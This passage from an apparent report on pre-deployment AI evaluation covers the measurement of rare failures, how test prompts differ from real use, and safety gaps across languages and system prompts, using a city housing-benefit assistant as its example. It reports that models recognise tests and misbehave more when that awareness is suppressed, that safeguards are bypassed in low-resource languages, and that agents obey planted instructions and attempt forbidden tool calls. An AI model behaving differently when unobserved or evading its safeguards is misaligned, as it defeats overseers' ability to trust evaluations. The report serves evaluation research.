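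Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 such estimates against independent direct measurements, and 37 fell within a factor of three. With about 1,000 graded answers, the method could estimate rates down to roughly 1 in 100,000, whereas direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands of answers. The estimate depends on the slope staying roughly constant between the amplified model and the real one. The researchers also tried reweighting the amplified failures, which worked better when the failure took a single form. When it took several forms and the amplified sample lacked some of them, the reweighted estimate could be badly wrong, because of the same lack of overlap that makes reweighting fail with test prompts.

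The method estimates how often a specified failure occurs when a model answers given prompts repeatedly. It does not find unspecified failures or show what happens with other kinds of prompts. It also requires the full list of next-step probabilities from the model both before and after fine-tuning. Developers and anyone auditing a model with published weights have these, but an outside assessor who can only type prompts and read answers does not.

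## How test prompts differ from real use

Where a sample of test prompts comes from and what it leaves out determine whether the results apply to the people who will use the system.

### Where test prompts come from

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) describes the usual test suite as a mixture of hand-written, generated and real user prompts, chosen for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Such prompts are good for finding faults, but a system's failure rate on them is a poor guide to how often it will fail in ordinary use.

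Experts also tend to write complete questions. A housing adviser who drafts a prompt about a partner moving in will include the partner's income and the date of the move, because she knows both can affect the benefit. A resident may leave out both details, or may spread the same information over four messages instead of one.

Public benchmarks let an assessor compare systems on identical questions, but many are exams whose questions contain everything needed to answer them. A language model can generate thousands of prompts cheaply, but they vary only in the ways its instructions and training lead it to vary them.

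Logs of an existing service contain people's real wording, spelling mistakes and changes of subject, but they may not represent everyone's use. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they left out ChatGPT Enterprise, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. Logs also depend on what the old system could do. If a city's previous assistant never answered questions about appeals, residents will mostly have stopped asking them. A city launching its first assistant has no logs to draw on.

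No source of test prompts reliably includes the uses that a new system will create. Tenants might start pasting in letters from their landlords, for example, and asking whether the letters are legal. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay as an example of unintended uses that emerged after release, and add that people may change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs. If the assessor grades only the answer, the test also leaves out what the user does with it.

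### A medical experiment with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much can go wrong between a model's knowledge and a user's decision. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

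The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

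Some of the loss occurred before the models gave their advice. Participants decided what to tell the model, and the models mentioned a relevant condition less often in these conversations than when they had the whole scenario:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the whole scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
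| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some necessary information, and in seven of those 16 the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One received the correct advice, to seek emergency care, but the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

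The rest of the loss occurred after the models gave their advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition about twice as often as participants named one in their final answers. In a typical conversation, the models suggested about two possible conditions, and only 34.0% of all their suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants then named, 38.7% were correct, so participants were not very good at picking the right ones from the models' suggestions.

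Cheaper tests, using exam questions or simulated patients, would not have predicted these results. The researchers gave the models 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the participants using it in that scenario succeeded. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, and their results varied much less. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. They also named relevant conditions most often in different scenarios than real people did.

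The models in the experiment date from 2024, so its percentages can't be used to predict how a current system would perform. Newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether people using them would do better. The participants were also acting out scenarios, which covered only common conditions, without the stress of a real illness.

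### Claims built on isolated answers

The 600 prompts for the housing-benefit assistant resemble the part of the medical experiment in which the models received the whole scenario. They support the claim that the assistant answers complete questions correctly about 99% of the time. The city may want to make the more useful claim that residents who consult the assistant will know what they are entitled to.

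Suppose that 30 of every 100 residents leave out a fact that changes the answer, and that the assistant asks for it in half of those cases. The other 15 residents get an answer that fits the question they typed but is wrong for their household. If the assistant answers 99% of the remaining 85 correctly, and one in ten residents who get a correct answer misreads it, about 76 of the 100 end up with a correct understanding of their benefit. These figures are invented, but they show how an assistant that is 99% accurate on complete questions could still leave about a quarter of residents wrong about their benefit.

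"Not assessed" is the better label for the wider claim until residents have tried the assistant. Labelling it "argued" would assume that residents state every relevant fact and read the answer correctly, and Bean and colleagues' results are a good reason to doubt that. An assessor can test part of this assumption with little work by deleting a decisive fact from each of 100 existing prompts and counting how often the assistant asks for it.

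Participants using a language model may have felt well advised, and only the comparison with the control group showed that they would have done at least as well without it. To claim that its assistant helps residents, the city has to compare residents who use it with residents who use the website or the telephone line.

### Models that recognise a test

Test prompts can also differ from real use in ways that let a model recognise them as tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. If a model behaves differently in tests, its results may not carry over to real use, even under conditions that the assessor tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) notes that the International AI Safety Report 2026 lists evaluation awareness as a key development of the past year.

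Researchers usually measure how well a model recognises tests by showing it transcripts and asking whether each one comes from a test. They summarise the answers as an AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found values of up to 0.83 among nine leading models.

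*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with twelve models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each model, the researchers first searched a list of 20 questions for the combination of up to five that best brought out its ability to tell the two apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models. The researchers treat these scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly. The bound holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

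Williams and colleagues found a larger gap. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work, and it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most tests were recognisable from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

Models that seem to recognize a test are sometimes only recognizing its format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models whose weights anyone can download. On ordinary transcripts, 24 of them told tests from real use better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When test questions and real questions each appeared in both exam style and casual style, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well dropped to about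 chance.

An assessor can't rely on a model's outputs to show whether it suspects a test. Heidari and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of six open-weight models. For every model, the classifier could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign that it suspected a test, and the internal signal on a given prompt barely predicted whether the output would mention a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also reports that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never stated such a suspicion.

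### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test and still answer as it otherwise would. To show that this recognition changes behaviour, researchers have to keep the task the same and alter only the signs that it is a test.

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, with and without added statements about the situation. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it added that the situation was real. That the models were a little more cautious in both cases doesn't fit the idea that a model behaves well only when it is being watched. The effects also varied widely between models. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and wording showed a statistically significant effect, but calling the situation hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's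 compliance by 30 percentage points.

The researchers also checked whether their measures of awareness correlated across models. Only one of fifteen correlations was significant, so a recognition score can't replace a test of behaviour.

A more direct method is steering, in which researchers strengthen or suppress the internal activations associated with recognising a test while the model works. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the company suppressed activations linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more.

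In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used interpretability methods to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions from an operator, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that the model may be somewhat more willing to take part in misuse in real life than the tests indicate. Alternatively, the model may detect misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same in real use and the suppression removed a working safeguard.

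An assessor can't correct for a model's recognition of tests by assuming that it always behaves worse in real use. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) contains one example in which steering a model towards awareness of being tested made it comply with a harmful request it had refused, and another in which steering it away from that awareness did the same. The model's view of what is being tested may matter more than whether it recognises the test. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries.

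These studies measured refusals and misconduct rather than the accuracy of factual answers, so they apply mostly to safety claims. Heidari and colleagues recount that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. The housing assessor's accuracy figure is less open to this problem than a claim that the assistant refuses to help forge a tenancy agreement. To check that claim, the assessor could present the same 50 requests in test format and again inside ordinary-looking conversations, and report both refusal rates.

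### Replaying real conversations

Real conversations can supply prompts that are realistic and hard to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. Williams and colleagues use the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour to forecast how often it will occur after release.

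The researchers compared such forecasts with what happened after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real figures, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. With an error of that size, a forecast of 10 cases in 100,000 replies would mean a real rate of about 6 or 18.

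The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a fault in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

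When the rate of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts selected because they had caused trouble before, replay was right 92% of the time and the existing tests 54%. But overall, a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates did about as well as replay. For GPT-5.4, replay beat that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It did better on faults whose rates had changed, beating the forecast in 8 of 11 categories.

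Replaying conversations largely removed the problem of models recognizing tests. According to Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils deployment simulation to predict AI risks*, GPT-5.2 judged 5.12% of replayed conversations to be tests, which is close to its rate for real conversations.

Assessors outside the company can use public collections instead. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a set of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose to a factor of 2.44. Systems that act through tools are harder to replay, because the new model may issue commands that the old one never did, and the assessor has to supply the results. OpenAI has another language model make up these results, using the original conversation and a copy of the code. OpenAI has since simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received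 roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This compares two models inside a simulation, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast checked against real use.

Replay can't show how users would have responded to the new model, because the earlier turns were with the old model and the conversation ends at the new model's reply. A user might have corrected that reply, misunderstood it or given up. In the medical experiment, some participants left out the right condition after the model had mentioned it, and replay would have missed that failure. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating further turns, but they were forecasting faults in the model's replies, not what users took from them.

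Replay also misses rare faults. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing among a million replayed ones. The housing assistant has no predecessor whose conversations the city could replay. Transcripts from the telephone service would help with wording and topics, but telephone advisers ask for missing facts, so residents' questions would look more complete in the transcripts than the ones the assistant will receive.

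### Field tests with people

In a field test, a system's intended users try it, and the assessor records what they ask, understand and decide. NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which began in 2024, includes field testing as one of its three levels of evaluation, alongside model testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any public release in healthcare.

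The city could invite 300 tenants to ask the assistant about their own rent. Each tenant would then write down what they think they are owed and what they would do next, and an adviser would check the answer against the tenant's papers and correct any mistake before the tenant acted on it. The test would cover incomplete questions, long exchanges and misreadings together, so the assessor wouldn't have to guess how common each one is. If another 300 tenants used the existing website, the city would also learn whether the assistant is better than the website.

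Field tests take a lot of work for each observation. Finding no severe errors with 300 tenants would put no tighter a limit on the rate of such errors than finding none with 300 typed prompts, and it would take many hours of an adviser's time. The participants are also a selected group. In the medical experiment, 493 people started and did not finish, most of them before they had seen a scenario, and everyone had to speak English. Tenants who know that an adviser will check their understanding may read more carefully than they would at home. Paying participants to act out scenarios is easier to organise and lets the assessor include unusual cases, but then the assessor decides which facts the participant has.

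### Releasing to a small group first

A developer can also release the system to a small share of users, watch the results, and expand the release if they are good. These users have their own purposes and their own money at stake, so a staged release can reveal uses that nobody planned. Because fewer people have the system, a fault that testing missed also harms fewer of them.

A small rollout exposes fewer users to harm, but it can also miss rare failures. If the city starts with 2% of an expected 10,000 questions a month, the system will answer only 200 in the first month. If it makes a severe error once in 1,000 answers on average, there is an 82% chance that none of those 200 will contain one. The city also has to look for errors itself, because a tenant wrongly told that she isn't eligible may neither apply nor complain. Having an adviser grade a random sample of the answers is more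 reliable than counting complaints.

Early users may not resemble later ones. People who volunteer for a new online service are likely to be more at ease with computers, and perhaps with English, than those who arrive once the city has closed the telephone line. The city can avoid this by offering the assistant to a random selection of everyone who visits the benefits page, but random selection doesn't help with changes over time. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical fault varied more within the life of a single model than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because the company changed system prompts during that time. Good results from a small release in March wouldn't cover the questions that residents ask when the benefit rules change in April.

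## Languages that were not tested

All 600 test prompts for the housing-benefit assistant were in English, so the overall error rate could fall anywhere in a wide range if many residents write in other languages. Tests of language models in many languages do not support narrowing that range by assuming that the assistant does about as well in Spanish or Polish as in English, or only slightly worse.

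### Why behaviour changes with language

Language models learn mostly from web text, where some languages are far more common than others. Even French, one of the better-represented languages, accounts for only 4.3% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call a language "low-resource" when little digital text and few language tools exist for it. Farsi counts as low-resource despite having more than 60 million native speakers. A model trained on less text in a language tends to misread more questions in that language and write it less clearly.

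Developers also do most safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, in English. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested how well this training carries over to other languages. They took two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 that other developers had modified to remove the tendency to refuse, and retrained them either in English alone or in twelve European languages. They then sent each model 1,400 harmful requests per language. After English-only training, the larger model gave harmful answers to almost no requests in English, but to an average of 9.1% in six less-resourced languages and to 19.8% in Slovenian. Training in all twelve languages cut that average to 0.8%. For the smaller model, English-only training worked better in those six languages, with harmful answers to 3.3% of requests, compared with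 6.0% after training in all twelve.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside four families of small models for a reason that refusals might fail in such languages. They averaged each model's internal activations over harmful English prompts and over harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages, a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. They computed the same difference in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and measured how much of the English direction it contained. The share was under 10% for most pairs of language and model, although it reached about 27% for Swahili in Llama. Because these are measurements of activations, they suggest a possible cause but not how often refusals fail in those languages.

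Filters can have the same weakness as models. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) cites research in which filters designed around English became much less accurate when prompts were fully adapted to African languages. The housing assistant's output filter for abusive language might miss an insult in Somali, or delete a harmless Somali sentence because one word resembles an English insult.

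What counts as harmful also varies with place and culture, as does the way a refusal is phrased. One prompt in a test of respect for copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, and the Canadian evaluators pointed out that the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Vij and colleagues found that models answering in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", so a grader looking for an English-style refusal could miss these refusals.

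### Loss of competence and loss of safeguards

A model may do worse in a language because it understands less, or because it understands a harmful request and fails to refuse it. Assessors need to grade these failures separately, because a model that doesn't understand a request can look safe. The annotator who graded Telugu answers for Vij and colleagues marked many of them harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question.

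Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give another example in *Lost in Translation?*. Someone asked a model in Kannada for help with a fraudulent email, and it replied with facts about the Kannada language and Karnataka silk. Across the three models tested, 49% to 60% of answers in each of the six languages were neither refusals nor harmful. The share in English was 56%, so such answers are not limited to the other languages.

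Gaikwad excluded prompts that asked for copyrighted text from his results. The model reproduced English song lyrics on request but couldn't write fluent Yoruba, so counting those prompts would have made it look better behaved in Yoruba than in English.

Models also answer in the wrong language, and even a correct answer about housing benefit is of little use to a resident who can't read it. In the tests by Vij and colleagues, one model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and another 42% in Mandarin. More than 75% of one model's answers to Telugu prompts were in English.

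The assessor can record whether each answer is in the resident's language, whether it addresses the question, and whether it is right. Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of similar difficulty helps to test claims about refusals. If the assistant can write an ordinary letter to a landlord in Somali, its refusal to forge a tenancy agreement in Somali is more likely to be a real refusal.

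### The institutes' joint exercises

Vij and colleagues report the largest official comparison of languages, a joint exercise by government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The evaluators tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and attempts to make a model override its instructions. A third model graded the answers, and then people who knew each language graded them again. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable or encourage harm.

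The report calls the models A and B without saying which is which. On average, 85.1% of A's answers and 73.7% of B's were acceptable. Most other languages scored slightly lower than English, and none was more than about 10 to 15 percentage points lower. Results differed widely between kinds of prompt, which the averages don't show but the findings for five of the languages do.

| Language | Compared with English |
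|---|---|
| French | Within about 1 point on average; 6 to 8 points better on some privacy prompts, 8 to 10 points worse on attempts to override instructions |
| Japanese | Attempts to override instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time with one model (26.3% in English) and 33% with the other (23% in English) |
| Korean | Of 127 such attempts where the model's answers differed by language, 98 succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English |
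| Farsi | 21 answers were unacceptable where the English answer was acceptable |
| Cantonese | Unacceptable answers were about equally likely in either language |

On privacy prompts, English did worse than several other languages. It scored about 8 points below the best of them with model A and 14 points below with model B. Results also differed between the two models, by up to 31 points in Kiswahili on the same kind of prompt.

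The exercise had taken place by February 2025, with models that are now old, and most results come from a single run and very few human graders per language. Its figures show how unevenly a single model can perform, but they can't be used to predict how a current system will behave.

A later exercise by the same network tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools such as email or file search. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two agents handled 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay dropped. Some tasks were harmful requests. Others were harmless requests, but either a file or web page contained a planted instruction to steal data or money, or the request was vague enough that the agent could do damage by accident. To pass, an agent had to refuse the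 harmful requests and, for the others, either complete the task safely or ask for clarification.

The larger agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. Overall, the larger agent did better in English than in the other languages, but the smaller one did not. No language was consistently safest across the kinds of task. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about eight points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

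These pass rates also depend on both safety and competence. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Similar failures occurred in other languages, and translation caused some of them. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool's records, the agent could not find that person even if it understood Hindi well.

### Models that were weaker in English

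In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They gave each one 315 harmful requests, ten times in each of ten languages, and collected 1.9 million answers. Twenty-two configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek, and two of the five from Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would have predicted.

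The 61 configurations come from only 16 models, run with different amounts of randomness, so the 22 that showed the reversal are not independent findings. But the reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second set of prompts. The researchers considered whether Grok seemed safer in other languages only because it misunderstood the requests. Only 2.2% of its answers showed signs of this, and after correcting for them, Grok still did 6 to 9 points worse in English than in every low-resource language. The researchers do not know what causes the reversal.

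To separate the possible sources of failure, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, which test designers developed to compare people who sit different exams. In their version, the chance that model j answers prompt i safely in language L is

σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)]),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The first bracket contains the model's general robustness θ and an adjustment δ for how that model does in that language. The second contains the prompt's difficulty in English β, the general difficulty of the language γ, and any extra difficulty τ that this prompt has in this language. The factor α expresses how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. On this analysis, 44% of the prompts were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The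 prompts the researchers had used to align the scales are not part of these counts.

The effect of a language therefore depends on the model and the prompt. An assessor can't estimate a system's score in another language by reducing its English score by a standard amount, or assume that the English score is the highest. Only testing the system in that language can show whether it scores higher or lower than in English, and by how much.

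### What a small test permits

Gaikwad reports that in 2023 Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time using low-resource languages. To see whether a newer model's safeguards were also weaker outside English, Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 75 harmful requests in English and machine translations of them in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A small grading model marked as unsafe none of the 75 answers to the English requests and 35 of the 375 answers to the translations, or 9.3%. Gaikwad calculates that a difference this large would arise about once in 800 tests if the true rates were equal.

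That calculation treats the 375 results as independent, although they come from the same 75 requests in five translations. English had no failures in 75 answers, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.9%. The other five languages had between five and eight unsafe answers each, which is far too close to rank them.

The automatic grading is a bigger problem, because nobody who speaks the languages checked it. If the grader wrongly flagged 9.3% of harmless answers in the five languages and none in English, that error would explain the entire difference. If it missed harmful answers, the real gap would be larger. Gaikwad acknowledges this weakness and notes that the highest Yoruba rate, 24% on one group of prompts, is based on six answers that no Yoruba speaker has read.

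The test took about two hours on a laptop. Its results are enough to warn that this model's safeguards may be weaker outside English, but an assessor would need speakers of the five languages to check the prompts and the grades before reporting that the safeguards fail 9% of the time.

### How to test another language

The first step is to choose which languages to test, based on who is expected to use the assistant. The city can look at interpreter bookings, telephone records and the local census. It should allow for residents who currently struggle through in English or ask a relative to call, but would use their own language if the assistant offered it.

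Speakers of each language then check the translations. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to rate 945 translated prompts from a published safety benchmark. The raters found 40 that were poor or unintelligible and another 66 with noticeable problems. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". In the institutes' exercise, a Malay translation turned "forge" someone's handwriting into "copy", which made the request sound innocent. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt became in a particular language, so bad translations do not account for the overall pattern. But they did produce some of the most extreme results, which an assessor looking for rare severe errors has to get right.

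A perfect translation may still be something no resident would write. Canadian evaluators translated the prompts into formal Farsi, but people often chat in an informal Farsi that differs substantially. Zhang and colleagues also asked speakers to examine 30 well-translated prompts with unusually large gaps, and the speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. The assessor should therefore add prompts that speakers write from scratch. For example, Polish-speaking tenants could describe their own rent problems as they would to a friend, including any English office words they normally mix in.

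The assessor also has to validate the grader separately in each language. Vij and colleagues found that automated and human grades differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. Usually, the automated grader had accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In Farsi, it missed refusals that did not come at the beginning. Of 400 answers one model gave in Japanese, the automated grader marked 41 as unacceptable, while the human graders marked those 41 and 40 more, which raised the measured failure rate from about 10% to about 20%. The true disagreement may be higher, because the human graders could see the automated grades.

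In the agent exercise, which kept the verdicts separate, people disagreed with one automated grader on 15% to 36% of tasks and with the other on 23% to 41%, depending on the language. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Seah and colleagues found that the automated graders were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than people, so no single correction would work for every language.

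Severe errors may be too rare to appear in an ordinary validation sample. For each language, the assessor can write 50 answers that each contain a severe error, mix them with correct ones, and count how many the grader catches. If the grader catches only half and then passes all 299 answers in a sample as clean, the assessor can conclude that severe errors occur in fewer than 2% of answers. With a perfect grader, the same result would put the rate below 1%. To reach that 1% bound with the weaker grader, the assessor would need 598 answers, all passed as clean.

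Repeating some prompts is also worthwhile, because Zhang and colleagues found that answers in low-resource languages varied more from run to run. The report should give a separate result for each language, with the number of prompts and who graded the answers.

### Five languages for the housing-benefit assistant

Suppose the city expects questions in English, Spanish, Polish, Bengali and Somali, and wants to show that severe errors occur in fewer than 1% of answers in each. By the formula given earlier, each language requires 299 prompts with no severe errors, or 1,495 in all. The March test already covers English, provided configuration HB-1 is unchanged, so the assessor needs 1,196 new prompts. Grading the answers at five minutes each would take about 100 hours, and the graders would need to know both the language and the benefit rules.

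The invented results below include the answers that were materially wrong as well as the severe errors.

| Language | Share of questions | Prompts | Severe errors | Materially wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85% | 600 | 0 | 6 (1.0%) |
| Spanish | 7% | 299 | 0 | 5 (1.7%) |
| Polish | 4% | 299 | 0 | 4 (1.3%) |
| Bengali | 3% | 299 | 0 | 12 (4.0%) |
| Somali | 1% | 299 | 0 | 24 (8.0%) |

The city could now mark the bound on severe errors as established in all five languages. Weighted by expected use, about 1.2% of all answers would be materially wrong, so the city could truthfully announce that the assistant is nearly 99% accurate in five languages. But Somali speakers would still get a materially wrong answer about one time in twelve, and the interval for their error rate runs from about 5% to 12%. The city may decide to send Somali questions to a human adviser, but it can only do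 so if the report gives the Somali result separately.

To be 95% confident that all five bounds hold together, the assessor needs 459 prompts per language with no severe errors, or 2,295 in all. If the assessor wants to allow for one severe error in a language and still show a rate below 1%, the plan should include 473 prompts in that language from the start. The prompts must be reasonably independent.

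All these results apply to an assistant that searches the March collection. Adding documents in Spanish or Somali would create a different configuration to test separately.

### Arguing from a related language

Some residents will write in languages that the city has not tested, and an assessor may hope to infer how the system will perform in them from its results in similar languages. Related languages share vocabulary and grammar, and training sometimes affects a model's performance in them similarly. Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained the smaller Llama model in one language at a time and found that, after the same training, its failure rates were similar in Polish and Czech, and in Portuguese and Spanish.

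Polish and Czech are closely related, yet the standard version of that model, as Meta released it, gave harmful answers to 2.25% of requests in Polish and 12.95% in Czech. Czech and Slovak are even closer, and the standard model's rates for them were similar, at 12.95% and 12.15%. But after English-only safety training, the larger model gave harmful answers to 3.2% of requests in Czech and 13.5% in Slovak. Two languages with similar rates in one model may therefore have very different rates in another.

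Shukla and colleagues found a similar split in India. Hindi and Gujarati belong to the same branch of the Indo-European family, but the average rate of harmful answers was 6.1% in Hindi and 22.0% in Gujarati. The rate in Kannada, which is from a different family, was 21.1%. An automated grader produced these figures and no human checked them, so part of the difference could come from the grader.

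Zhang and colleagues' statistical model could predict fairly well which prompts each system would handle safely in a language, even when it was fitted without any data from that language (AUROC 0.875). An assessor could use such predictions to choose difficult prompts for a first test in a new language, but not to estimate the failure rate reliably.

Evidence from a related language can support the label "argued" if it comes from the same configuration and the same kind of task, and if a sample in the new language is consistent with it. If a few residents write in Portuguese, for example, the assessor could have a Portuguese speaker write 60 questions and grade the answers. If none contained a severe error, that sample alone would establish a severe error rate below about 5%. The assessor could then argue for the tighter bound of 1%, on the stated assumption that severe errors are no more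 common in Portuguese than in Spanish. A single severe error among the 60 would be a reason to withdraw the argument and run the full test. If the assessor tests no Portuguese prompts, Portuguese should stay under "not assessed", however good the Spanish results are.

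## Changed system prompts and settings

The housing-benefit assistant used version 7 of its system prompt throughout the March test. Suppose a manager at the city later adds the line "Keep answers short." The model, the documents and the residents' questions stay the same, but the model now receives a different input with every question.

### How a system prompt reaches the model

Before each answer, the operator's software joins the system prompt, any tool descriptions, passages from the document search, the earlier conversation and the new question into one sequence of text, with markers separating the parts. The language model uses the whole sequence to calculate a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over what users write,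 but its effect still depends on the other text in the sequence.

The assistant receives the system prompt with every question, so amending it can affect every answer, whereas an amended guidance note affects only the questions for which the search returns it. If the instruction "Keep answers short" leads the assistant to leave out exceptions, it may do so for every resident whose case depends on one. The March test sampled 600 questions but used only one system prompt, so adding questions would not show how much the error rate varies between prompts.

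### Experiments that change only the prompt

Researchers measure the effect of a system prompt by giving the same model the same tasks under different system prompts. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, did this with six models acting as agents in regulated fields such as finance and education. Each agent had four or five simulated tools and received requests, most of them manipulative, for data it was not supposed to access. The neutral system prompt contained an instruction to use the tools to help the user. A cautious version added a paragraph about checking authorisation before any tool call, and an encouraging version added one about calling tools proactively. The table gives the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call, with each figure based on about 750 runs.

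| Model | Neutral | Cautious | Encouraging | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 |
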